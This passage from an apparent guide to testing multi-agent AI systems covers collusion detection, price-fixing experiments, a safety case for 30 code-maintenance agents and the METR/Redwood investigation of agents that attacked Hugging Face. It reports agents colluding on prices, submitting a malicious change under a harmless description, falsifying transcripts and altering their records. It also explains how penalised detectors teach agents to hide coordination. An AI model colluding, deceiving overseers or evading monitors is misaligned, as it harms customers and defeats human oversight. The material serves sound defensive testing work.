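| Persona and thinking about others | Yes (p = 0.02) | 18% | Yes (p < 0.001) |

The practical criterion is of little use for deciding whether one particular group is coordinating, which is usually what a tester wants to know. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed it at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected to pass by chance. The evidence became strong only when Riedl combined hundreds of groups.

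A higher synergy score didn't mean better coordination either. Riedl considers the groups that were told to think about others to be the best coordinated, because their agents took distinct roles and were aligned on the shared goal. Yet these groups had the weakest synergy results in the table, and they didn't win significantly more often than the others. Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but that groups with more of both did better.

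All the agents react to the same "too high" or "too low", so some of the dependence comes from shared feedback. Riedl checked for this by comparing the groups with simulated agents that mechanically halve the range and ignore each other. In a version of the emergence-capacity test that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, only the groups told to think about others differed significantly from that baseline (p = 0.025). This is the most relevant evidence that agents were adapting to one another, but it is modest because it comes from one of many tests in the paper.

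Riedl also ran 100 groups per instruction with each of four other models, with uneven results. When each model's groups were pooled, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 passed the practical criterion, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not. Yet the Gemini groups won most often, and a different statistical test of the same criterion gave a positive result for them under two of the three instructions. All these models were old by 2026, and a guessing game without messages is very different from maintaining software.

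### When the score comes from the method

Noise looks like information in a short run. For two unrelated quantities that can take $a$ and $b$ values, the mutual information calculated from $N$ rounds comes out too high by about

$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

bits on average. Two agents with two choices each have four combined states. Over 20 rounds, their current state will therefore seem to reveal 0.32 bits about their next one even if every choice is random. Over 200 rounds, this falls to 0.03. In the guessing game, the groups that won fastest also left the shortest records, so the bias was related to success. Riedl dealt with this partly by comparing only the first ten rounds.

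Coordination is harder to measure in larger groups. The full decomposition has 4 parts for two agents, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. For six agents it has more than 7.8 million, and Riedl and Rosas call it intractable for groups of six or more. Riedl's pairwise measure avoids this problem but can't detect a pattern that exists only among three or more agents. Large groups also contain many pairs. The 30 maintenance agents form 435 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 22 of them even if no agent influenced any other.

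A more basic problem is that researchers don't agree on what synergy is. The decomposition has four unknown parts but only three equations, so researchers have to define one part separately. Riedl and Rosas explain that no definition can have all the properties researchers want. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and an outcome happens only if both choose 1. One common rule sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Another definition, which Riedl and Rosas work through, gives 0.31 bits for the same data.

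Under some definitions, agents that never interact can still show synergy. For example, suppose two agents never affect each other and each repeats its own last move. Each agent's move gives 1 bit of information about the pair's next moves, and together they give 2 bits. Under the smaller-contribution rule, the redundancy is 1 bit, so the remaining bit is counted as synergy. The redundancy measure in Riedl's main analysis gives the same result. A good baseline corrects for this by preserving each agent's habits. One of Riedl's shuffles reorders rounds in blocks of two, which preserves only about half of the steps from one round to the next, so part of a habit might still be counted as synergy. Shifting one agent's whole record in time relative to the other's would preserve nearly all of both habits and break only the alignment between them.

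Riedl and Rosas recommend stating which definition was used and repeating the analysis with a second definition from a different family. They also advise running the software on cases with known answers, including the two in the table of random bits. This takes little time and would catch a surprising number of mistakes.

### Borrowing a partner from another run

Shuffling in time doesn't control for the release calendar, because it also breaks the link between each agent and the calendar. Two agents that merely read the same date would still score above the shuffled baseline.

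The maintenance company can build a better baseline from separate runs. The tester starts 20 runs from the same saved state, with the same releases and security holes at the same times. The tester then measures the mutual information between agent A and agent B in the same run, and between agent A and the agent B from each of the other runs. Agents from different runs share a model, instructions and calendar, but can't have influenced each other. If the mutual information is 0.32 bits within runs and 0.31 across them, the shared causes explain nearly all of it. If it is 0.32 within runs and 0.05 across them, something that happened during each run linked the two agents' behaviour.

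A link between two agents' behaviour in the same run may still not mean that one influenced the other. A server crash, for example, would affect both agents in that run and none in the others. Testers can check the logs for such events, but the surest way to separate influence from a hidden common cause is to change something deliberately.

### Finding groups from the inside

Agents' outputs may be a poor guide to which agents form a group. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) instead examine hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally. They estimate the mutual information between the hidden states of each pair of agents and use these estimates as the strengths of the links in a network. An algorithm then searches for the best way to split the network in two.

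For example, four agents might have a link of 0.6 between A and B, another of 0.6 between C and D, and links of 0.1 between all the other pairs. Separating A and B from C and D cuts links totalling 0.4, while separating A and C from B and D cuts links totalling 1.4. The algorithm picks the cut with the lower total, with a correction that discourages it from splitting off one weakly linked agent. Repeating the process on each half reveals smaller groups within larger ones. Berg and colleagues also divide the average link within the two halves by the average link between them. For the chosen cut, the ratio is 6. A ratio near 1 means the cut is meaningless.

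Berg and colleagues tested the method on 12 small neural networks, each rewarded for making the same choices as others in its group. The networks formed three groups of four, each containing two pairs. In four of five repetitions, the first cut kept every group intact, and further cuts revealed all six pairs every time. When the researchers swapped two agents between groups halfway through training, rewards dipped and recovered, while the network of links changed to match the new groups.

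The control used 12 agents, each trained separately to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time, although they had never had contact. Standard methods that sort agents by behaviour found three perfect groups. The method based on hidden states found none, with a ratio of 1.01, as long as each agent received its own random inputs during measurement. When all the agents received the same inputs, this method also found the false groups.

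This control also casts doubt on the main result. In the test with rewards, agents received the same target as part of their input only if they were in the same group. This shared input could have produced much of the grouping that the method found, whether or not the agents influenced each other. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information can't distinguish interaction from common input, and they suggest using the method for screening rather than to detect collusion.

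They have also not yet tested the method on language-model agents that talk to each other. Their language experiment used one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which read short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. The method recovered the teams that the texts described, with a ratio of about 1.09. But when a text labelled Alice and Bob as a team while describing Alice working closely with Carol, the method followed the label. The maintenance agents' message board is full of labels like this, and some of them will be out of date.

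Another approach is to train a probe to detect collusion, as *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) does with four openly available models. Such a probe may only learn to detect the instruction to collude. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) therefore adds agents that receive the same instruction but refuse it. It also reports a test in which researchers trained the goal of colluding into the model, so no instruction mentioned collusion. The probes still identified these agents, which suggests they can detect more than the wording of a prompt.

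All these methods need the model's internal numbers, which a company can record if it runs an open model on its own machines but usually not if it rents one.

### Cutting a channel

The clearest way to test whether one agent influences another is to remove the channel through which the influence would have to pass. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation and needed the other's result. All four agents shared the store, but their instructions didn't mention other agents and described the store as part of each agent's own workspace.

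Abrahamsson and colleagues gave pairs of agents a shared store, and both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. When each agent instead had a private store with exactly the same commands, the pair succeeded in none of 50. A second researcher from the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written description and got 47 successes with the shared store and none with private stores. Making the store private changed only who could read what, so it was a stronger test than removing the store, which would also have changed the agents' tools and instructions.

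Small details in the instructions affected whether agents read one another's notes. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra did so in 50 of 50 runs when their instructions included the clause "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, they did so in only 1 of 50, because they had looked before their partners had written anything. This is one more reason to test with the exact instructions that the company will use.

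Counting contacts between agents can also mislead. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks both saved a result under the name "eighth_term". One then read the other's number, decided it was wrong and submitted its own. A log of who read whose notes would record this as contact, though it changed nothing.

The maintenance company can do the same with its message board. In half the runs, each agent gets a private board that looks normal but shows only its own posts. Suppose the other agents wait for the informal reviewer's approval in 16 of 20 runs with the shared board and 3 of 20 with private ones. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the shared board is helping to sustain the habit. The test doesn't show which messages matter, or whether their content matters at all.

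### Changing the message, its timing or its sender

A tester can find out whether the content of messages matters by replacing them instead of removing them. Zhang and Emu did this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), using pairs of agents that pass internal numbers instead of text. They compared no message, the real message, a message about a different problem, and a message the receiver had produced itself, which tests whether the receiver needs another agent. On one mathematics test, real messages raised a small model's score by 15 percentage points. Messages about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so more than half of the benefit did not depend on what the sender knew about the problem.

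Delaying messages helps to show whether one agent is influencing another or both are following the same schedule. If the tester holds back every message for 30 minutes and agent B's approvals also come 30 minutes later, B is probably responding to the messages. If B still approves changes at the start of every hour, something else sets the timing. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a related design, comparing agents that exchange messages four times with agents that work alone until a single exchange just before the decision.

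Replaying history is the most precise of these tests. The tester restores the moment just before agent B approved a change by agent A, then has B decide again 50 times with the original message and 50 times with an edited one. If B approves in 45 of 50 replays after the original message, "tests pass, please approve", and in 20 of 50 after an equally long message about something else, the request raises the approval rate from 40% to 90%, but B often approves without it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of replay, which measures one decision with the history held fixed, from letting the agents continue after the change. The tester needs to do both, because a small effect on one decision may fade or grow as other agents respond to it.

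Replacing a member shows whether a pattern depends on a particular agent. The tester can swap the informal reviewer for a copy of the same model with no memories. If the others stop waiting for the reviewer's approval, the habit depended on the old reviewer's history. If they keep waiting, the reviewer's name or position may be enough to sustain the habit. Using a different model changes much more than the reviewer's history. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that adopted arbitrary conventions and so coordinated poorly with unfamiliar partners. In a cooperative cooking game, *Beyond Task Success* found that coordination depended strongly on which models played which roles, and that teams often completed their tasks despite redundant actions and late replies. When the company swaps a member, it should therefore measure redundant actions and late replies as well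 as completed jobs.

Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages, because copies of one model may predict what the others will do. Cutting communication channels wouldn't reveal this. The tester can instead tell an agent that its peers now run on a different model, change nothing else, and see whether it behaves differently.

### Which test to use first

A tester without access to the models' internals can proceed in this order:

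1. Describe the suspected pattern precisely, such as "agents A and B approve each other's changes within a minute", and record every shared cause that might explain it.
2. Compare agents within the same run and across separate runs with the same events. If the pattern is equally strong in both, look at the model, the instructions and the calendar before looking for messages.
3. Give the agents private copies of the channel they seem to be using, in a random half of the runs.
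4. If the pattern weakens, replay saved moments with edited messages to find out what the agents respond to.
5. Calculate synergy only if the group keeps failing a requirement and no pair of agents explains it. Use long records and a few agents or subgroups, and repeat the analysis with a second definition.

Synergy comes last because it needs the most data and its result is the hardest to interpret. It is still worth measuring because any comparison of just two agents' actions would miss a pattern like exclusive-or.

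A tester with access to internals can first partition the network of hidden states, before turning to the private channels. This may narrow 435 pairs of agents down to a few suspicious groups, which saves many runs. The tester should then check those groups with the same interventions, because the partition may only reflect which agents have been reading the same files. The tester still has to judge separately whether any coordination found is harmful.

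If making the boards private makes no difference, the agents may still be coordinating by another route, such as file names or comments in the code. OpenAI's agents did so through a service for downloading packages. The tester should then make the other resources in the inventory of shared resources private too, one at a time.

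## Telling harmful coordination from useful coordination

Suppose the tests show that two maintenance agents influence each other, and that each approves the other's changes within a minute. Each may have learned that the other works carefully, in which case the quick approvals save time and do no harm. Or they may have stopped checking. The approvals look the same in the logs either way, so the tester needs other evidence. Four questions help to tell the two cases apart.

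| Question | Answer if the habit is useful | Answer if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company permit this coordination? | Yes, reviewers may rely on a colleague's test results | No, reviewers have to check each change themselves |
| Who bears the cost? | Nobody, because faulty changes are no more common | Customers, when faulty changes get through |
| What would independent reviewers have done? | Approved the same changes | Rejected some of them |
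| Does the habit persist when it no longer helps with the task? | No, the agents check more slowly when nothing is urgent | Yes, they approve within a minute even on quiet days |

Whether coordination is harmful depends on whether it was permitted and how much damage it does. The comparison with independent reviewers shows how much of the damage comes from the coordination, and removing the benefit shows whether the benefit is what keeps the coordination going. Coordination that stops once the benefit is gone may still be harmful, since sellers who fix prices would also stop if it earned them nothing.

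None of the questions is about what the agents intended. If a faulty change reaches the payment system, customers lose the same amount whether the agents secretly colluded or were habitually careless. Intent is also hard to establish, because a model's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its action. For this reason, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), a study of AI agents that set prices, doesn't treat the agents' written plans as evidence of why they acted.

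### Pricing, where theory supplies a baseline

In most kinds of work, nobody knows exactly what independent agents would have done. Pricing is the clearest exception, because economists can calculate it. In a Bertrand game, sellers set their prices at the same time and customers favour the cheaper ones. At the competitive price, no seller can earn more in a single round by changing its own price. The monopoly price is what one owner of all the sellers would charge. The collusion index places the observed profit between these two benchmarks:

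$$\Delta = \frac{\text{observed profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

If the sellers would earn 100 under competition and 200 under a monopoly, and they actually earn 170, the index is 70/100, or 0.7. They have captured 70% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring.

In Lee's simulated market, four sellers each pay 1 per unit for their goods. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. If all four charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per round. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others still charge 2.05, it earns 0.34 and each rival earns 0.08. Independent sellers are strongly tempted to undercut each other, so lasting high prices need an explanation.

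The index can mislead when prices rise above the monopoly level. If all four of Lee's sellers charged about 2.71, roughly 80% of customers would buy nothing, and profits would fall to the competitive level. The index would be zero even though the price was twice the competitive price. Lee therefore also reports a price index, which uses the same formula with prices in place of profits. It would be about 1.9 here, well above the monopoly value of 1.

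### High prices without a conversation

Researchers were studying price-fixing by software before language models could do it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their programs never communicated, but over hundreds of thousands of rounds they learned to charge prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level.

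Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone don't prove collusion. Economists also look for a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. Their programs had learned such a scheme. When one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to the old level. An earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak found even larger effects among programs with no memory, which couldn't have punished anyone. Those programs may simply have failed to learn how to compete.

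Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents based on language models reach high prices much faster. Their main experiment paired two GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no means of communication except their prices. To find out why prices stayed high, they restored saved moments from finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with text that expressed concern about a price war. The agent then set significantly higher prices, which suggests that the concern in the notes was at least part of the cause.

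Anthropic ran a pricing game with groups of three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. This is a clear case of harmful coordination on the main criteria, since the agents were supposed to compete and customers would pay more because of the agreement.

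When the agents had no direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker. Sellers with identical costs would also end up with matching prices if they competed hard, so the case for collusion depends on how far the matched price was above the competitive one. Anthropic doesn't report that difference or the number of runs.

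### How much depends on the wording?

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1. As in the original, Garra used two versions of the instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion, and ran each 21 times. One version stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged exploration and mentioned that a seller can sell more by undercutting its competitor.

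Under the first wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. Under the second, 29% did, and the average price was below the competitive level. The original GPT-4 agents charged above the competitive price under both wordings, and charged more under the first. The new model therefore reproduced the effect of wording but not the high prices under both wordings.

How a company connects the model to the market also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two set-ups in markets where the cheapest seller wins all the customers. Agents that saw the full price history and set one price every round could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of the market and periodically chose a set of probabilities from which a program drew their prices. When these agents played each other,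 prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing the model and its instructions is not enough. They also avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that most experiments use unrealistically similar sellers. They ran agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one factor at a time.

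| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Differences in patience or information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size left prices almost unchanged. Adding a third seller raised prices, and they came close to the competitive level only with five sellers. The collusion index corrects for changes in the benchmark prices, which make percentage price differences hard to compare across group sizes. In Lee's market, for example, the monopoly price is 54% above the competitive price with four sellers, but would be only about 31% above it with two.

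Lee tested whether mixing models from different companies helps. He ran 11 combinations of four sellers 20 times each, for 200 rounds per run, using each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. Markets with only Claude agents captured 79% of the extra monopoly profit, those with only Gemini agents 72%, and those with only DeepSeek agents 24%. Markets with only GPT agents captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, not because they competed. This is the weakness of the index described above.

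Mixing models was not enough to reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini agents were more collusive than single-model markets of the models they combined, while those that included Claude agents were less collusive. Only the market with one agent from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. This is broadly consistent with Keppo and colleagues' result on model size, which also showed that using different models does not guarantee independent behaviour.

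Lee's results also make it harder to assign blame. The Gemini agents pushed prices up, but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that charged a few cents below them. Once a mixed market had settled, the Gemini agents responded to a new price cut only about one time in five, so they did little to punish undercutting. By the standard of Calvano and colleagues, this is weak evidence of a punishment scheme. Customers still paid the high prices. A tester who only wants to know whether the group does harm can report the prices and let others decide how the law classifies the behaviour.

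A company that lets agents set prices should test the exact instructions and set-up it plans to use, along with a few reworded versions, and report both indices for each. To check whether agents punish price cuts, the tester can force one agent to cut its price for a single round and watch how the others respond.

### Collusion among agents that are meant to cooperate

The maintenance agents don't set prices, and economics has no formula for how often a reviewer should reject a change. One way round this is to build test tasks with a known best outcome. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with three kinds of task: assigning software jobs, scheduling hospital patients and arranging meetings. The agents share a goal and talk before acting. A program can score every possible combination of actions, so it can also calculate each agent's regret, which is how far the agent's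 score falls short of the best it could have achieved given what the others did.

Nakamura and colleagues then gave two randomly chosen agents a secret channel. The agents' instructions didn't encourage them to collude, and the control runs were identical except that everybody used one public channel. The researchers compared the two conditions on two measures:

- Coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. It rises if the pair does well compared with the rest.
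- The judge score is a language model's rating, from 0 to 5, of how collusive the messages look.

Across 19 models, with 10 random starting points each, the secret channel raised the judge score by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the change may be noise. The paper reports that the advantage rose in 58% of models, or 11 of 19. Nineteen coin tosses would give 11 or more heads about a third of the time.

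The secret channel reliably changed what the agents wrote, but not what they did. It is also debatable how sinister the messages were. In one example, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking, recommends another and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which would be good teamwork if done in public. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. A second public channel with the same capacity as the secret one would be a useful control.

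One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a significant rise in coalition advantage when the researchers ran it from 50 starting points. But they had picked it because it looked bad in the first round, and they call the result exploratory. The findings were clearer when they told the pair to put its own score first, which raised coalition advantage in 15 of the 19 models. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in control of shared supplies were much better at achieving their goals than pairs without it. The maintenance company should therefore watch its informal reviewer more closely than an agent that only updates libraries.

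### Making a baseline for reviewers

The company can make its own baseline for the two agents that approve each other's work. The tester plants a known fault in each of 40 changes and has agent B review every change twice, each time restoring the system to the same state, saved just before the review. One review hides the author's name and the other shows agent A's name. Suppose B rejects 30 of the 40 changes when the name is hidden and 14 when it sees A's name. The reviews with the name hidden show roughly what an independent reviewer would have done, so B's relationship with A accounts for about 16 fewer rejections.

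A third version, with the name of an agent that B has never worked with, would show whether B is lenient towards A in particular or towards any named colleague. The tester should also repeat the experiment with changes that have no faults. If B approves these faster when they come from A, and still catches the faults in the faulty changes, the company benefits from the coordination and has no reason to stop it.

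To test whether time pressure explains the habit, the tester can give the agents a week with few jobs and no release. If B still approves A's faulty changes within a minute, saving time is no longer a good explanation. This doesn't prove collusion, since agents may continue a habit for no reason, but the company would have to fix the habit either way.

### Reading 70,000 messages

These tests work when the tester already suspects someone. To find coordination that nobody suspects, people usually start by reading what the agents write. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research into the agents that attacked Hugging Face shows how hard this is with many agents.

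The raw record of the agents' main message board had about 20 million entries. Agents had begun their messages with the same two letters, so the investigators searched for those letters and narrowed the record to 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Reassembling the fragments left about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages, plus a few thousand items the investigators couldn't classify. They and an OpenAI researcher also examined the excluded entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

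OpenAI found most of the 1,300 or so transcripts by searching for the part of the package service that hosted the board. This kind of search finds agents that used the known channel, but it can miss agents that coordinated somewhere else. METR checked for gaps by tracing only 100 random messages back to their authors, and any tester can do the same.

METR says the AI agents that did most of the reading were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly.

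The AI analysts' errors of judgement were more worrying. When an agent in the attack submitted a malicious change under a harmless description, the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR did not catch its AI analysts lying, but could not rule it out, because the analysts ran on one of the models in the attack.

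Results also depended on the investigators' search criteria. A narrow search found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own records. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering, found around 50%. Neither figure is wrong, but if a company set an alarm at 30%, only the second would trigger it.

An AI search found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of transcripts. The search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board, so METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher. According to METR and Redwood's summary, agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans rather than the scorer. The falsifications they found were easy to notice, but investigators are most likely to find that kind.

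A tester should therefore measure how well an AI reader works before relying on it. Two engineers could label 300 random messages without seeing the AI's labels. The sample has to include messages that the AI labelled harmless, because checking only its alerts would not show which harmful messages it missed. When harmful messages are very rare, the tester should add some known harmful ones to the sample.

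### Why most alerts are false

Like the weekly check for a coming collapse, even a good detector of harmful coordination produces mostly false alerts if what it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 95% of harmful runs and 2% of harmless ones. The chance that a flagged run is really harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} \approx 4.5\%$$

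In 100,000 runs, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also 1,998 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 22 would be real. An engineer who had investigated 20 false alerts in a row might well stop taking them seriously.

A second test of the flagged runs helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. The table applies when the second test has the same error rates as the first and the company acts only when both tests raise an alert.

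| Tests | Harmful runs flagged, of 100 | Harmless runs flagged, of 99,900 | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Two independent tests | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Two tests, where the second repeats half of the first's false alerts | 90 | 999 | 8% |

If the two tests make mistakes independently, adding the second means the company misses five more harmful runs but avoids 1,958 false alerts. The second test helps very little if both tend to make the same mistakes. Two language models that read the same transcript are likely to share mistakes, because they will often flag the same messages as suspicious.

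Combining different kinds of evidence works better. An AI reader can search the messages, and the tester can then run the hidden-name experiment on any pair of agents it flags. Odd wording may cause a false alert, but it is unlikely to affect how many planted faults a reviewer catches. In *Colosseum*, however, agents' words and actions often did not match. If the company acts only when both the messages and the behaviour look suspicious, it will miss agents that collude without discussing it, so it should also run the behavioural test on a few pairs that the reader did not flag.

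The 95% detection rate in this example may also be unreliable. Testers need harmful runs to measure how many a detector catches, and they usually produce them by telling agents to collude. Nakamura and colleagues found that such instructions raised the judge score by at least one point in 15 of 19 models, while a secret channel without the instructions did so in only two. A detector that catches nearly all instructed collusion may therefore catch far less of the collusion that arises without instructions.

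### Punishing what the detector sees

Even if a collusion detector works, it is risky to train agents by penalising them whenever it raises an alert. Training then rewards any change that stops the alerts, whether the agents stop colluding or collude in ways the detector can't pick up.

Suppose there are 100 harmful runs and the detector catches 95. After training, it catches only 9.5 on average, and the company considers the 90% drop a success. If the other 85.5 runs have become harmless, only 14.5 harmful runs remain. But if the agents have learned to hide the coordination in half of those 85.5 runs, about 57 harmful runs remain. The detector then catches about 17% of harmful runs instead of 95%, but the company cannot tell this from the alerts because their number is the same in both cases.

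The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked hard to alter the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, which revealed the same plans. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, so the agents had never learned to treat it as something that might be graded. If that is right, leaving the reasoning out of training helped to keep it readable.

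The maintenance company probably rents its model instead of training it, but it can create the same problem in other ways. Engineers may keep rewriting the instructions until the alerts stop. Agents with long memories may also learn to avoid certain words in their messages because changes get blocked when those words appear.

Penalising the harm itself is safer. In Garra's pricing experiment, a warning in the instructions reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. When Garra then made the sellers expect to pay damages for overcharging, prices fell close to the competitive level, even under the instructions that had produced the higher prices. Customers can see a high price however a seller words its plans. The equivalent for reviewers would be to score them on how many planted faults they catch, regardless of what they write to each other.

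If a channel or permission is causing harmful coordination, the company can remove it without penalising the agents. The company should also keep at least one detector that has no effect on the agents' training, instructions or scores, and whose results they never see. If the other detectors raise fewer alerts while this one raises as many as before, the agents have probably learned to hide their coordination from the others.

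## Deciding on release and testing again as the system changes

The company has now recorded failure rates, recovery times and a few suspicious patterns of behaviour, and must decide whether to let the 30 agents work on the whole repository. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases for such decisions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developers of the most capable AI models, who would have to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy, even if only their own staff will use it.

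### A safety case for the maintenance agents

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the agents won't change the payment system without approval". The evidence might be 100 runs without an unapproved change. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is often the weakest part. Here it has to include a reason why agents that behaved well in a sandbox will behave the same way in real use, even though they may have noticed they were in a sandbox.

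The company's main claim could be that these 30 agents, with this version of the model and these instructions, tools and permissions, can maintain the code for 12 weeks without breaking a requirement more often than the company has agreed to accept. The table divides this claim into smaller ones, and the first five match the company's five requirements.

| Claim | Rests mainly on | Evidence | What could undermine it |
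|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agent changes the payment system without approval | A built-in limit | Only an engineer's login can merge changes there, and attackers failed to get round this | An agent obtains the login |
| 2. No agent obstructs another in a dispute | Tests | Runs with conflicting orders | The agents recognised the tests |
| 3. A change with an unanswered report against it stays out | A built-in limit | The merging program refuses such changes | Agents stop filing reports |
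| 4. The agents never break more than three services in an hour | Tests and a built-in limit | Full-size runs, and a cap of three services updated per hour | One update breaks other services that depend on it |
| 5. Every security hole has exactly one agent within 15 minutes | Monitoring | A program checks every minute and calls an engineer after ten | The program doesn't know about the hole |
| 6. Engineers can stop the group within a minute | Tests | Unannounced drills that cut the agents' access from outside | A leftover program keeps running |
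| 7. The group still behaves like the one that passed the tests | Monitoring | Weekly checks on live work | The group changes in a way nobody measures |

Tests alone can't support the main claim. After 100 week-long runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3% a week, which gives a 31% chance of failure over 12 weeks. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says an assured system might fail no more than once in a million demands. If each maintenance job counts as a demand and the jobs are independent, the company would need about 3 million jobs without a failure to support that figure. At 2,400 jobs a day, this would take almost three and a half years, and the group would have changed long before then.

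The company should therefore replace tests with limits on what agents can do, where it can. Claim 2 would be much stronger if no agent had permission to disable another's account or kill its processes. Somebody would still have to test that limit, but trying to get around one restriction is easier than predicting every conflict between agents.

The supports also need to fail independently. Anderson criticises safety cases that rely on evidence that current models don't pursue the same hidden goal in every situation. Something in a shared environment, such as text that every agent reads, could make many agents misbehave at once without such a goal. He advises running monitors on a different model from the agents, ideally from a different family. If the maintenance company's monitor shares the agents' model, text that misleads the agents may also mislead the monitor, and claims 5 and 7 could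 fail together with claim 2.

### AERoS, a process built for robot swarms

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct guidance on building a safety case for emergent behaviour. The paper points out that existing robot standards cover individual robots but not interactions between them. Its six-stage process adapts University of York guidance on machine-learning components, and its example is a swarm that collects, stores and returns jackets at public events. Each stage produces part of the safety case, and engineers go back to an earlier stage when they find a problem.

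In the first stage, scoping, engineers describe the cloakroom and the robots' sensors and short-range radio, list hazards such as a blocked path, and write safety requirements for the whole swarm before anyone designs its behaviour. The same stage applies almost unchanged to language-model agents.

The second stage turns the requirements into numbers. For example, fewer than 10% of the robots may be standing still outside the delivery area at any time. Abeywickrama and colleagues set separate thresholds for normal operation, for operation with faults and for the worst case. The swarm must have fewer than one hard collision a day without faults, and fewer than two with faults. The maintenance company's requirements don't have separate thresholds like these. It would help the company to decide how much more slowly the group may respond to security holes when three agents have failed.

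The cloakroom also limits the demands on people's attention. One trained person monitors between 5 and 20 robots, and fewer than five robots may request help at the same time. The maintenance company needs similar limits. If a tenth of its 100 jobs an hour need approval, one engineer has six minutes for each and no time for anything else.

Other thresholds would be nearly impossible to test, although they look precise. One allows less than a 0.1% increase in hard collisions when a tenth of the robots lose communication. Taken literally, this threshold would require a tester to count more than ten million collisions under each condition to detect an increase that small, and the swarm has fewer than one a day. Testers should check how many runs a threshold needs before writing it into a safety case.

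In the third stage, engineers specify the test data. They decide which conditions to cover, how often to repeat them and what data each robot may use, such as data only from robots within five metres. They also define success. For example, a box counts as delivered only if all four of its feet are in the delivery zone. For the maintenance agents, engineers similarly list everything each agent can read and define what counts as a repaired bug.

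The fourth stage, designing the behaviour, carries over least well. Swarm engineers write or evolve the rules that each robot follows, then check what the swarm does. The model behind the maintenance company's agents was trained by its developer, so the company can change only the agents' instructions, tools, permissions and surroundings. It can still keep the log of design decisions that AERoS requires.

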